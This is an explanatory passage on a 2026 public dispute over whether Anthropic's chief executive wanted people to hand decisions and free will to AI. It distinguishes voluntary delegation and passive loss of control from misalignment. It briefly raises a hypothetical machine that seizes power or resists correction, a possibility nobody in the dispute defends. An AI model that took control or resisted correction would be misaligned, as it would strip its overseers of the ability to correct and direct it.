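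Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposed letting AI govern but thought that giving it more independence in particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, was clearly desirable in many cases. He accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

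Anthropic and its competitors both had a commercial interest in this argument. Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market the week before, and its competitors could gain by making it look hostile to human freedom. In February, Amodei had told *The New York Times* that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address such remarks. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they made worse decisions than AI.

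The dispute was about whether people should willingly hand decisions to a system that works well, not about misalignment. Handing over decisions this way could lead to passive loss of control. Nobody in the dispute defended a machine that seizes power or resists correction, and Anthropic said it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. *Keep The Future Human*, a campaign essay, opposes both having control taken and giving it away, warning that "we will lose (or cede) control" to AI. But the two call for different remedies. Alignment research could help with a machine that takes control against people's wishes, but it can't determine how much control people should give away.

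Politicians may not find that distinction useful. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate, said in the same week that God had given dominion over the Earth to humans, "not to robots, not to agents". This draws a sharp line between humans and machines, and people can accept it without having a view on whether AI systems have dangerous goals. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing decisions over to AI will feed a public backlash.

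The slogan is less useful for deciding particular cases. According to the declaration, "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems." Amodei could sign that sentence and still want AI to drive every car, because people would have chosen to let it, while someone else could sign it and want a human to drive every car. By September, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code, so the company had delegated a great deal of work while its managers remained, at least formally, in charge.
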